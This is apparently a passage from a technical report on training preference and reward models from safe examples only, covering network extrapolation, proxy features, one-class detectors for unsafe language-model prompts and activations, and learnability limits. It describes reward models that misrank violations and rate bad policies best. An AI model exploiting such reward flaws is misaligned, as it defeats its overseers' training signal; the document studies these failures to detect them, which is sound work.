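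How neural networks extrapolate depends on their design. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a result about two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Outside the training data, the network's predictions approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. The proof assumes squared error and an idealised, infinitely wide network, but in the paper's experiments the predictions of ordinary networks also became nearly linear, usually just beyond the edge of the data.

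Xu and colleagues also trained networks on a linear function. The networks extrapolated it well when the training examples covered all directions, but much worse when one input had been constant during training. If that constant is zero, the reason is similar to that for the linear model. An input of zero contributes nothing to the first layer, so training leaves its weights at their random starting values. A violation that changes the input to 1 makes the score depend on those random weights.

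Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, found that standard networks typically continue the trend at the edge of the data. If a network has even one layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values, its outputs soon level off instead. This prevents extreme scores, but a violation can still score too high. If the score rises with smoothness among full stops, for example, it may level off near its maximum, and a rolling stop would still outscore most full stops. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that the theorem about ReLU units does not automatically apply to smoother ones. A single GELU unit, a common smooth type, flattens out on one side, but a network of them diverged on both sides in their test.

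Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern for images and text. Across eight datasets, predictions tended to drift towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input. They did not test preference models, where a similar drift would be only partly reassuring, because a violation with a middling score would still score higher than every full stop below the middle. The drift may also be slight, since a rolling stop is similar to a full stop.

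Accuracy on more data of the same kind cannot show which of these patterns a model will follow. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two identical networks on a sine wave between −π and π. One received the raw input x, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an average error of 0.3% inside that range. Between π and 3π, the network given x had an error of 155.9%, while the other's error was still 0.3%.

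Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on any attempt to tell two candidate functions apart using only data from the training range. For at least one of the two, the chance of identifying it correctly is at most

Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

where n is the number of observations, ε is the typical difference between the functions within the range, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 observations and a difference one-twentieth the size of the noise, the limit is 60%. Two reward functions that differ only in the weight on violations do not differ at all on compliant behaviour, so ε is zero and the limit is 50% for any n. The theorem concerns noisy measurements rather than comparisons, but the same holds for safe-safe pairs, because both reward functions predict the same probability for every one of them.

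Lukas, summarising a 2025 conference paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, describes a related result about reward models whose scores are used to train a policy. If a bad policy's behaviour makes up only a tiny share of the training data, some reward model can have a very low average error on those data and still rate that policy as the best one. A safe-only dataset contains no rolling stops, so if each drive counts as a single choice, such a reward model exists however low the permitted error. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show how often training produces such a model.

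### The satisfaction score in the stop-sign baselines

The rule's satisfaction score was one of the baselines' features but did not help them reject violations, perhaps because of how STL handles equality. The rule requires the speed v to be zero, which STL expresses as two conditions, v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0. STL scores the pair by the lower of v and −v, which is never above zero. A car that stops properly gets exactly zero, however cautiously it drives, and a rolling stop gets a negative score. Because all compliant trajectories have the same score, training only on safe examples cannot change the feature's weight.

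Karagulle and colleagues knew about this ceiling, which would have prevented their own method from ranking compliant trajectories, so they replaced the condition v = 0 with a variable that is plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity otherwise. The score of a compliant trajectory can then depend on other parts of the rule, such as how far from the sign the car stops. But they do not say which version of the formula they used for the baselines' feature, so a constant score is only a possible explanation.

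As printed, even the revised formula can't give a score above zero, because it also requires v ≥ 0 at all times, to rule out rolling backwards, and a stationary car scores exactly zero on that condition. The paper's method did rank compliant trajectories, so the code presumably treats this condition differently.

The baselines could also have failed even if the satisfaction score varied within training pairs. Suppose the participant liked the car to stop close to the sign. Stopping closer means a smaller margin and a lower satisfaction score, so the model would learn a negative weight on that score. It would then favor violations, because their scores are below zero. Karagulle and colleagues released their code and data, so anyone could test the first explanation by checking whether the satisfaction score ever differs within a training pair.

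### Features that stand in for the right one

A model can also learn a proxy, a feature that accompanies what people want in the training data but is not what they want. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in three simulated robot tasks, using 52,326 computer-generated comparisons for each. In one task, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The reward model ranked 97.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but a robot trained on its scores succeeded in only 60.3% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for a robot trained on the true reward. The reward model scored the worse robot higher, so the problem was the reward model, not the robot's training.

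In most training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model had learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored better than feeding the person. As in the waiting-time example, the model extended a trend past the boundary where it stops holding.

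In another task, the robot had to reach for a target. Fast movement was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. It succeeded in 10.0% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for a robot trained on the true reward. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved its performance, but did not help the feeding robot, because the position of the spoon is relevant to feeding.

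Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a proxy in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. Their robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which always had the same colour in the training data for a given task, so colour could stand in for size. For picking up the cube, a Bradley-Terry model trained on images ranked 83.3% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but only 16.7% after the researchers swapped the colours. For pulling the cube, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%. Like the SVM's 31%, the accuracies after the swap are far below chance because the proxy favoured the wrong option. Accuracy fell much less when the model received numerical descriptions of the scene instead of images.

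Language reward models can also rely on proxies. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) identifies response length and style as features that can influence the predicted reward without affecting the true reward.

### Checks that separate the causes

The table gives a check for each cause. Most of the checks require a few labelled violations, which the engineer can simulate or make by editing compliant examples. The engineer uses these violations only for diagnosis, not to train the preference model.

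| Possible cause | Check | Result that suggests this cause | Can more safe examples cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs don't reveal the violation | Train a separate classifier to recognise violations from the same inputs | It does no better than guessing | No |
| A feature reveals the violation but is constant in training | Calculate the feature's difference within every training pair | All the differences are zero | No |
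| The model relies on a proxy | Test pairs in which the proxy and the intended feature disagree | The scores follow the proxy | Sometimes |
| People prefer the violation | Show people safe-violating pairs and point out the violation | They still choose the violation | No |

**Missing information.** Tien and colleagues hid the position of the food from the feeding robot's reward model. The trained robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. More comparisons cannot replace a missing input, and adding the input may not be enough either, because a new feature that marks violations will be constant in safe-only data.

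If the classifier succeeds, the inputs contain the necessary information, but the preference model may still fail to use it. In Tien and colleagues' third task, scratching an itch, the reward model had enough measurements to work out whether the robot had scratched properly, but it failed until the researchers added a feature that encoded this directly.

**A constant feature.** Checking features one at a time can miss a combination of features that never varies. For example, if speed and noise always rise together by the same amount, the engineer cannot tell from the data which one people dislike. To find such combinations, the engineer can put the difference vectors of all the training pairs into a matrix and look for directions in which they barely vary. If a safe example and a violating one differ mainly in such a direction, the training data provide little support for how the model ranks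 them.

Another check is to train several copies of the model from different random starting points. If they agree on safe-safe pairs but disagree on violations, the training data don't determine how to judge violations. Agreement on violations proves little, because all the copies may extend the same trend from the safe examples. Rocha and colleagues report that groups of deep networks made confident errors far from their training data.

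If a feature is the same in every compliant example, adding more compliant examples will not make it vary. The engineer could replace it with a graded measure that does vary among them, such as waiting time, but the model would have to extrapolate to a waiting time of zero. Adding very short full stops would shorten that extrapolation but would not reveal a sudden drop at zero. Aguilar and colleagues show that observations from just outside the training range can distinguish between functions that agree inside it. At a stop sign, though, such an observation would be a car that almost stops, which is already a violation.

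The colour swap directly tests for a proxy if the engineer suspects the right feature. Tien and colleagues looked for unknown proxies by calculating how much a small change in each input would change the score. At a stop sign, an engineer could also gradually raise the car's lowest speed from zero and plot the score. If the score rises steadily, the model is treating the violation as more of something people liked.

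Additional safe examples can stop a model from relying on a proxy if they separate the proxy from the intended feature. Suppose passengers care only about smoothness, but the smoothest full stops in the data also have the shortest waits. The model may then score a rolling stop higher because it has no wait. Adding smooth stops with long waits and abrupt stops with short waits would correct this, but the model might still prefer the rolling stop for its smoothness.

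Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task, but the standard methods improved only slightly. More varied data helped more. When they trained one standard model on images from four tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, its accuracy after the colour swap rose from 16.7% to 53.3% for picking and from 5.3% to 58.7% for pulling.

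In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) chose the comparisons that would most reduce the model's uncertainty and used the answers to build a complete ranking. This gave better average results than standard training in all six of their small test tasks, but the statistical evidence is weak because there were only five runs per task.

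Hwang and colleagues got the best results by also recording the reason for each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and training the model to explain the choice by that reason. With all four tasks, accuracy after the colour swap was at least 96%. This worked because the cubes differed in size in every pair. In a safe-safe pair, nobody can truthfully give "the other car ran the stop sign" as a reason, so recording reasons would not reveal the weight on violations.

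A model that ranks a rolling stop above a full stop may be correctly predicting what people prefer. Researchers can test this by asking people to compare the two, but someone who chooses the rolling stop may not have noticed that the car kept moving. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons cannot separate what people value from what they notice without further assumptions. Consistent answers are not enough either, because choices driven by a habit, such as favouring familiar formats, can fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

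The engineer should therefore ask the people making the comparisons a separate question, such as whether the car came to a complete stop, then point out the violation and repeat the comparison. People who change their answer had overlooked the violation. If others still choose the rolling stop, collecting more comparisons from them will not help, and the engineer has to take the correct answer from the traffic code.

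## Detecting violations with safe examples only

Recordings of full stops cannot teach a preference model to penalise rolling stops, but they do show what full stops look like. An engineer with no examples of violations can therefore build a system that rejects behaviour unlike any in its training data. If the car reaches zero speed in every recorded stop, the system can detect that a rolling stop is different and prevent it. Similarly, a robot that avoided unfamiliar ground would have stayed off the lava in Lavaland.

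The main argument for training on safe examples only is that nobody can list every violation in advance. A classifier trained on known violations may miss a new kind, and people who want harmful help from a language model keep inventing new ways to ask for it. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should model acceptable use, because this requires no assumption about the form of the next attack. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) add that labelled examples of unsafe behaviour rarely cover everything that occurs once a system is in use.

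The approach also uses features that a preference model has to ignore because they never vary in the safe data. These features are the best clues for a system that detects deviations, because any change in them departs from every safe example.

### How a one-class detector works

Engineers fit a one-class detector to safe examples only, and it flags whatever differs from them. They begin by describing each example with a list of features. In one of the simplest versions, they then calculate the average μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of each feature j among the safe examples. A new example x receives the score

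D²(x) = Σ ((xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)²

which is large if x is far from the average, measured against the usual spread. Finally, the engineers score some safe examples that they held back and set a threshold that only a few of them exceed, such as 5%. None of these steps requires a violation. If the features are correlated, the Mahalanobis distance, a more general form of this score, takes the correlations into account.

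Suppose a detector uses two features of a stop, the lowest measured speed and the hardest braking. In the recorded full stops, the lowest measured speed averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second because of sensor noise. The hardest braking averages 2 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the measurements are independent and follow bell curves, a score threshold of 6 flags about 5% of such stops. A rolling stop at 1.5 metres per second with average braking scores 900. The detector also flags a car that creeps over the line at 0.15 metres per second with average braking, which scores 9.

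But a driver who brakes to a complete stop for a child, at 6.5 metres per second squared, scores 81. The detector rates this legal stop as far more suspicious than the illegal creep because the score measures how unusual a behaviour is, not whether it breaks the rule.

Irrelevant features make subtle violations harder to detect. If the engineer adds 98 features that have nothing to do with stopping, an ordinary full stop scores about 100 and the 5% threshold rises to about 124. The creeping car scores about 109 on average, so it usually passes. The rolling stop is still easy to detect. This is a serious problem for language models because they represent a text with thousands of numbers.

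More flexible detectors follow the same steps. A Gaussian mixture model describes the safe examples with several bell-shaped clusters instead of one, and a one-class SVM learns a boundary that encloses most of them.

Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random violation as more suspicious than a random safe example. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Apart from ties, the AUROC equals how often the detector would reject the violation if it used its score to choose between a safe example and a violation paired at random.

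### Flagging unusual prompts

Ganguly and colleagues fitted their detector, T3, to about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions. T3 passes each prompt through three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each embedding, it calculates four features from the prompt's nearest neighbours.

For two of these features, T3 draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest safe neighbour. One feature records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and the other counts how many it falls inside. For the remaining two features, T3 draws a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts in the test. One records whether this ball contains any safe training prompts, and the other records what share of the safe training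 prompts it contains. Computing the four features for each of the three embeddings gives twelve numbers. T3 then scores the new prompt using a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM fitted to the same twelve numbers for safe prompts.

T3 did very well on several collections of toxic and hateful text, with an AUROC of up to 0.99. Its results on harmful requests varied much more:

| Source of the harmful prompts | AUROC, mixture version | AUROC, SVM version | Safe prompts flagged when catching 95% of harmful ones |
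|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 16% and 17% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 54% and 45% |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 67% and 59% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 59% and 68% |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 78% and 88% |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 81% and 88% |

On AdvBench, T3 beat every classifier in the comparison that had been trained with harmful examples. One of those classifiers, DuoGuard, did better than T3 on BeaverTails and XSTest, scoring 0.85 and 0.84. Simpler one-class detectors often did worse than chance. The Mahalanobis distance, applied to one of the embeddings, had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.23 on XSTest. These harmful requests lay closer to the centre of the safe data than most safe requests did, so a detector that treats unfamiliar requests as harmful can rank harmful requests as safer than safe ones.

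#### Harm or a different dataset

The harmful prompts in these tests came from the benchmarks, while the safe ones came from the same collections as the training data. A detector could score well by recognising the style of the familiar collections, without recognising harm. Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly all methods, including simple ones, could separate mathematics problems from texts about cooking or philosophy. They also report that T3 detects harmful prompts in more than a dozen languages. The tests would have to include harmless prompts from the benchmarks to show that T3 responds to harm and not to unfamiliar wording.

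On WildGuardMix, another collection of harmful and harmless prompts, T3's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90, but the test had two weaknesses. The safe half again came from the usual instruction collections, although WildGuardMix has harmless prompts of its own. The researchers also counted prompts as harmful if they were labelled harmful or marked as adversarial, so T3 gained credit for flagging harmless prompts that imitate an attack.

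A test on OR-Bench offers better evidence because both kinds of prompt came from the same benchmark. The researchers fitted T3 to 3,500 harmless prompts that tend to trigger unnecessary refusals, then tested it on 1,500 more of these and 600 toxic prompts. The two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93. Detectors fitted only to safe examples can apparently work fairly well if those examples include cases near the boundary. However, when T3 was set to catch 95% of the toxic prompts, it also flagged 22% to 25% of the safe ones.

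The most relevant test for a preference model used pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. Ganguly and colleagues treated the answers that people had chosen as safe and those they had rejected as harmful. Both answers in a pair reply to the same conversation, so a detector could not use topic or source to tell them apart. T3's AUROC was about 0.5, which is chance level, and no other method did significantly better. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of toxic material in the chosen answers, such as lists of profanities, and to the similarity of the paired answers, which may differ by a single word. They conclude that a detector fails when its safe examples contain the harm it should detect.

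This explanation is plausible, but the labels may matter just as much, because a rejected answer in this collection doesn't necessarily break a rule. The result therefore doesn't show that one-class detection must fail on pairs where one answer is safe and the other breaks a rule, but it does show that an AUROC of 0.97 on prompts from different sources is weak evidence that a method can rank two similar answers. The paper's appendix lists this Anthropic collection among the sources of T3's safe training data, so those 40,000 prompts may not all have been safe.

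T3 is also limited in everyday use because two of its four kinds of feature depend on the other prompts in the test. Without those two kinds, T3 flagged between 21% and 35% of safe prompts on four benchmarks, up from under 2%. These features work well when a test contains many similar attacks, since each attack then has close neighbours and the ball around it contains no safe prompts. A lone attack among ordinary prompts has only ordinary neighbours, so its ball is larger and more likely to contain safe prompts. When attacks are rare, T3 may therefore perform more like the version without these features.

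### Flagging unusual activity inside a language model

Chen and colleagues looked for unusual patterns in the language model's internal activity. They recorded this activity at the last token of the model's response, then passed it through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activity as 16,384 features, only a few of which are active for any one text. The researchers hoped this would avoid the problem of too many irrelevant features, because similar texts tend to activate the same few.

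Their frequency-mask method groups the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, depending on the model, and keeps only the set M of features that are active most often. It assigns a new example to the nearest cluster c and calculates

s(x) = Σ |zⱼ(x) − μ_cj|, summed over the features j in M

where zⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j and μ_cj is its average in that cluster. A high score means that the example differs from even the most similar group of safe examples.

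The tests covered six language models, each with about 206,000 safe examples. These included harmless examples from two of the benchmarks that supplied the violations, and refusals of attacks from the third, so differences in source helped detection less than in the tests of T3. The frequency mask's AUROC ranged from 0.76 on the smallest model to 0.94. A supervised probe, a simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples, reached 0.97 to 0.99. The frequency mask is more elaborate than a plain Gaussian mixture but gained little over it, averaging 0.904 against 0.903 on the five larger models.

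A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still miss many violations when few false alarms are allowed. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe examples, the frequency mask caught between 26% and 68% of violations, while the supervised probe caught between 88% and 96%. The frequency mask missed more than half of the violations on LLaMA3-8B, even though it had its best AUROC on that model.

#### Calibration with labelled violations

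The researchers then added two kinds of harmless text that the safe data had not contained: everyday passages from HellaSwag and the helpfulness part of the Anthropic data. At the same threshold, the frequency mask flagged between 12% and 92% of these texts. Counting them as safe examples lowered the mask's AUROC to between 0.27 and 0.75. For three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the mask tended to rate the harmless new texts as more suspicious than the violations.

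Violations and new harmless texts mostly fell into different clusters, which gave the researchers a way to correct the scores. Half of all violations fell into between two and nine clusters, and half of the new harmless texts into between one and three. No cluster belonged to both groups in any of the six models. They therefore replaced each score s(x) with

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

and fitted the numbers a_c and b_c separately for each cluster, using labelled examples. A single correction for all clusters would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Clusters with few labelled examples stayed close to a correction fitted to all the data. The value of a_c could be negative, which repairs clusters where violations lie closer to the centre than safe examples do.

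The labelled sample included 1% of the violations and 1% of the new harmless texts. The ranges below cover the six models, again with a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe examples:

| | Frequency mask before calibration | Frequency mask after calibration | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, with new harmless texts included | 0.27–0.75 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.95–0.98 |
| New harmless texts flagged | 12–92% | 0.2–4.1% | 1.7–7.0% |
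| Violations caught | 0–30% | 68–98% | 80–95% |

This test pooled all violations, whereas the earlier figures are averages over three categories, which may be why the uncalibrated detector caught fewer here.

The improvement is impressive, but the calibrated detector no longer relies on safe examples only. The evaluation set had about 314,000 violations, so a 1% calibration sample includes roughly 3,100 labelled violations, far more than the fifty violating pairs in the stop-sign experiment. Smaller samples also helped, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.89 using on the order of ten labelled examples of each kind. The calibration sample and the final test came from the same categories of violation and the same two sources of harmless text, so the results do not show how the detector would handle harmless text from a third source.

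Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many safe examples their method needs. With enough of them, the detector makes nearly the same decisions as an ideal version that knows the whole safe distribution, apart from errors in forming the clusters. The theorem doesn't show that the ideal version can tell safe examples from violations. The researchers point out that this also depends on what the violations are like, and safe data don't contain that information.

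### What correct examples can prove

Learning theorists have studied this limit since the 1960s. In a model that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, a learner starts with a list of candidate sets, one of which is the true set of permitted behaviours. The learner then sees an endless stream of permitted behaviours, in which each one eventually appears. It succeeds if at some point it chooses the true set and never changes its answer again.

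A learner that sees only permitted examples may have to choose between two possible rules for a stop sign. The strict rule permits only full stops, while the lenient rule also permits rolling stops below 5 mph. If the strict rule is true and the learner guesses the lenient one, no permitted example will ever contradict the guess, because both rules permit full stops. The learner can avoid this error by guessing the strict rule until it sees a permitted rolling stop. But if the lenient rule is true, the learner will wrongly reject rolling stops until one appears among the examples.

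Starting with the strictest rule solves the problem for two nested sets, but not for every collection. Suppose the candidate rules permit crossing the line at up to 4 mph, 4.5 mph, 4⅔ mph and so on, with a limit of 5 − 1/n mph for each whole number n, and one more candidate permits any speed below 5 mph. If this last rule is true, the fastest crossing in any finite list of permitted crossings is below 5 mph, so one of the stricter rules also permits the whole list. A learner that always guesses the strictest rule compatible with its data will therefore keep raising the limit and never reach the true one. If it instead jumps to "any speed below 5 mph" at some point and the true limit is slightly lower, no safe example will correct it.

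*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates the exact condition for success that Dana Angluin found in 1980. Each candidate set must contain a finite "tell-tale" group of examples that no smaller candidate inside that set fully contains. In the two-set case, one rolling stop is enough to form a tell-tale group for the lenient rule. In the larger collection, the rule "any speed below 5 mph" has no tell-tale group. Gold had already proved, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *Why Code, Why Now*, that no learner can identify the true set from correct examples alone if the candidates include every finite set and at least one infinite set. A learner given labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden behaviours can succeed for any countable collection.

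#### From learning a rule to detecting violations

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that detecting violations in this setting is no easier than identifying the whole rule. The paper concerns false statements, but the mathematics applies equally to forbidden behaviour. Let K be the permitted set and G the set of behaviours that some system can produce. The detector sees examples from K and can check whether any given behaviour belongs to G. It must eventually answer correctly whether G contains anything outside K. A detector can do this for a given collection of candidates for K if and only if a learner can identify K from correct examples.

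One half of the proof is simple, since a learner that has identified K can check every possible behaviour in turn for any that belong to G but not to K. For the other half, suppose there is a working detector. A candidate that lacks a permitted behaviour is ruled out when that behaviour appears in the stream. The stream never rules out candidates that contain all of K and something more, but the detector can test each remaining candidate as if it were G, and it will eventually report that these larger candidates contain violations. Choosing the first candidate on the list that passes both checks eventually identifies K.

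The paper's example does not illustrate the result correctly. Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists when the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. But a learner can identify the true set by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, because the smallest number in the set eventually appears. The error does not affect the proof.

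Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector sees all behaviours, permitted and forbidden, with correct labels. It only has to check whether each behaviour labelled as forbidden belongs to G, and report a violation if one does. If G contains a violation, the detector will eventually see it.

However, the theorem gives no sample size. If the system's only violation is the billionth item on the list, the detector will answer wrongly until it reaches that item, and an engineer watching it would have no sign that the answer was about to change. Karbasi and colleagues' result explains why labelled violations can help, but they leave open how many are needed.

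A cautious system can still be safe despite the negative result. A detector that accepts only behaviours it has already seen never accepts a violation, whatever the true rule is. It fails Karbasi and colleagues' definition because it also rejects permitted behaviours it hasn't seen. The theory therefore shows a limit on how well a detector can stay safe while allowing new behaviours, and adding safe examples cannot always remove that limit.

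Even the cautious detector depends on clean data. Li and colleagues describe a collection of candidate rules, each of which forbids exactly one behaviour. A learner can identify the true rule from permitted examples because only the forbidden behaviour never appears. If the examples may include a single mistake, the forbidden behaviour can appear too, and no learner can succeed. Recorded driving contains unlabelled violations, so the assumption of clean data often fails in practice.

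### When safe demonstrations reveal the rule

Safe demonstrations can reveal a rule if the engineer knows what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose a driver who always crosses a junction as quickly as the rules allow stops at the line, even though the car could have driven straight through. Driving straight through would have been quicker, so the engineer can infer that it must break a rule without ever seeing a driver do it.

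Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) turned this reasoning into an algorithm in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. It needs safe demonstrations, the cost function that each demonstrator was minimising, and a model of how the system moves and what its controls can do. From these, it generates trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrations and labels them unsafe. It then searches for a description of the forbidden region that fits both the safe and the unsafe trajectories. The algorithm is guaranteed to find part of the forbidden region, but not necessarily all of it. For example, if breaking a rule would have had a higher cost than obeying it, the driver had no reason to break it, so the driver's obedience reveals nothing about the rule.

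An engineer training a preference model rarely knows the cost, because the model has to learn the passenger's preferences. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) relaxes this requirement. Its method searches jointly for a cost and a constraint under which no small change would improve a demonstration without breaking the constraint. The engineer must still choose a family of possible costs and a family of possible constraints. If these are too broad, either a rule or the driver's liking for stopping may explain the same stop. Demonstrations of several tasks can help, since the constraint stays the same while the cost changes.

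This reasoning doesn't apply to comparisons between two safe examples. A driver who stops at the line could have rolled through, but a passenger choosing between two full stops has no such option, so the choice doesn't show whether the passenger would have avoided the violation. Replacing some comparisons with demonstrations by drivers known to obey the law could therefore add information about the rule, even if every example remained safe.

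*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) addresses the harder case in which the demonstrators' goals are unknown. Some behaviours can still be guaranteed safe if the rule limits weighted sums of known features. If two behaviours stay within such a limit, any weighted average of their features does too. The convex hull of the safe demonstrations, which is the set of all such averages, therefore contains no violations. For example, suppose that lowest speed at a stop sign is one of the features and is zero in every demonstration. It is then zero throughout the hull, so every rolling stop lies outside.

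The assumption about weighted sums can fail. A car can safely pass a parked van on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths goes through the van. The hull also doesn't determine whether behaviours outside it are safe. A system that forbids all of them is safe under the assumption, but it will forbid a gentle full stop that is longer than any in the demonstrations.

### The cost of rejecting safe behaviour

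The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system can do instead. A car that rejects an unfamiliar plan at a stop sign can usually make an ordinary full stop, so the passenger loses only some comfort. In an emergency, the unfamiliar manoeuvre may be the safe one, and a detector that stops the car from braking hard to avoid a child would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A chatbot usually refuses instead, so someone who asked a harmless question gets no answer.

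False alarms also outnumber correct flags when violations are rare. Suppose one response in a thousand from LLaMA3-8B is unsafe, and the frequency mask performs as it did in the first test, catching 46% of violations and flagging 5% of safe responses. Among 100,000 responses, it would catch 46 of the 100 violations and flag 4,995 safe responses, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Chen and colleagues warn that operators who face many false alarms may loosen the threshold and so let more violations through. They do not recommend replacing supervised detectors with these.

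Collecting more varied safe examples reduces false alarms, as the OR-Bench test suggests, but it can also make the detector less sensitive. In the stop-sign example, suppose the engineer adds recordings from cars with poorer sensors, and the standard deviation of the lowest measured speed rises from 0.05 to 0.2 metres per second. The car that creeps over the line at 0.15 metres per second then scores 0.6 instead of 9 and passes easily. The rolling stop at 1.5 metres per second scores 56, so the detector still flags it.

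Safe-only detection is therefore most useful where violations differ sharply from everything in the safe data and the system has a familiar alternative to fall back on. For harder cases, Ganguly and colleagues propose screening for unusual inputs with a detector like T3, then judging those near the boundary with a slower method that considers context. In a driving project, the slower method could be a person who reviews flagged drives. Each rolling stop the reviewer confirms gives the engineer a labelled violation.

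## Producing violating examples and checking that they are realistic

Confirming rolling stops one at a time is slow, and reviewers may never see the most dangerous violations. An engineer who needs hundreds of labelled violations can search existing footage, stage violations, simulate them or, for a language model, have another model write them.

| Source | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
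| Recorded incidents | Finding, cleaning and labelling footage | Violations that harmed nobody |
| Staged violations | A vehicle, a closed site and a safety driver | High speeds and real bystanders |
| Hand-built simulator | Building scenes and scripting behaviour | Realistic appearance, physics and reactions |
| Learned world model | Long training runs and slow generation | Events absent from its training data |
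| Perturbed safe trajectories | Very little | Other road users' reactions |
| Text from a model without safety training | Checking that each text breaks the rule | Subtle violations and other writers' styles |

Recorded incidents are real, but drivers are more likely to save footage of a crash than of a harmless rolling stop. A preference model trained on crash footage might learn to reject collisions but still accept rolling stops. The footage also takes work to prepare. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) obtained 6,194 usable crash clips from the 8,815 training videos in MM-AU, a public collection of accident videos, and the researchers had to estimate each car's path from the images.

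The same researchers also staged conflicts on a controlled route in Wisconsin, where a safety driver took a van slowly towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart in six trials. The driver braked for the dummy, so the researchers constructed the violation afterwards, as an alternative path in which the van drove on. A rolling stop is easier to stage because a driver can safely roll past a stop sign on an empty closed road, but the recording will lack cross traffic.

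Simulators can produce hazardous examples without putting anyone at risk. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) collected 88,000 clips of about five seconds each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Roughly half were hazardous. In these, a competent driving program controlled the car for one second, and then a script took over for four.

Perturbing a safe trajectory takes even less work. An engineer can take a recorded full stop and raise the car's lowest speed from zero to 1.5 metres per second, so the label is known from the edit. However, the other cars in the recording still behave as if the car had stopped, and the camera images no longer match its path. A generative video model can redraw the images. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* used this method on 158 scenes with edited paths for other road users. In the resulting videos, vehicles moved sideways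 by about 96% of the prescribed distance and pedestrians by about 84%.

For text, an openly available model without safety training can write harmful answers in bulk, as one did for RM-Bench. Someone still has to check that each answer breaks the rule, since a weak model may write a useless answer instead of a harmful one.

### Wrong physics and crude violations

If a simulator's physics are wrong, an attempt that would fail on a real robot can succeed in simulation. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) ran the same robot-arm tasks in simulation and on a real arm. One robot model, GR00T N1.7, put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm could easily push it out of place. Training a preference model on the simulated attempts would not have taught it to penalise bumping into the bin.

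How much such errors matter depends on the rule. A rolling stop is a violation whatever other drivers do, so a simulator can label it correctly even if cross traffic behaves unrealistically. A rule about giving way is harder to simulate. If simulated drivers always brake in time, cutting in front of them looks harmless, and if they never brake, every tight merge looks like a crash.

Simulated violations can also be too crude. The scripts in ReSim turned the wheel to a random angle, forced a sudden lane change, or disabled the brakes and applied full throttle behind another car. These clips suited ReSim's goal of training a video model to follow unusual paths. They would teach a preference model much less about rolling stops, because the scripted maneuvers are uncomfortable as well as dangerous, and the model could learn to reject only the discomfort.

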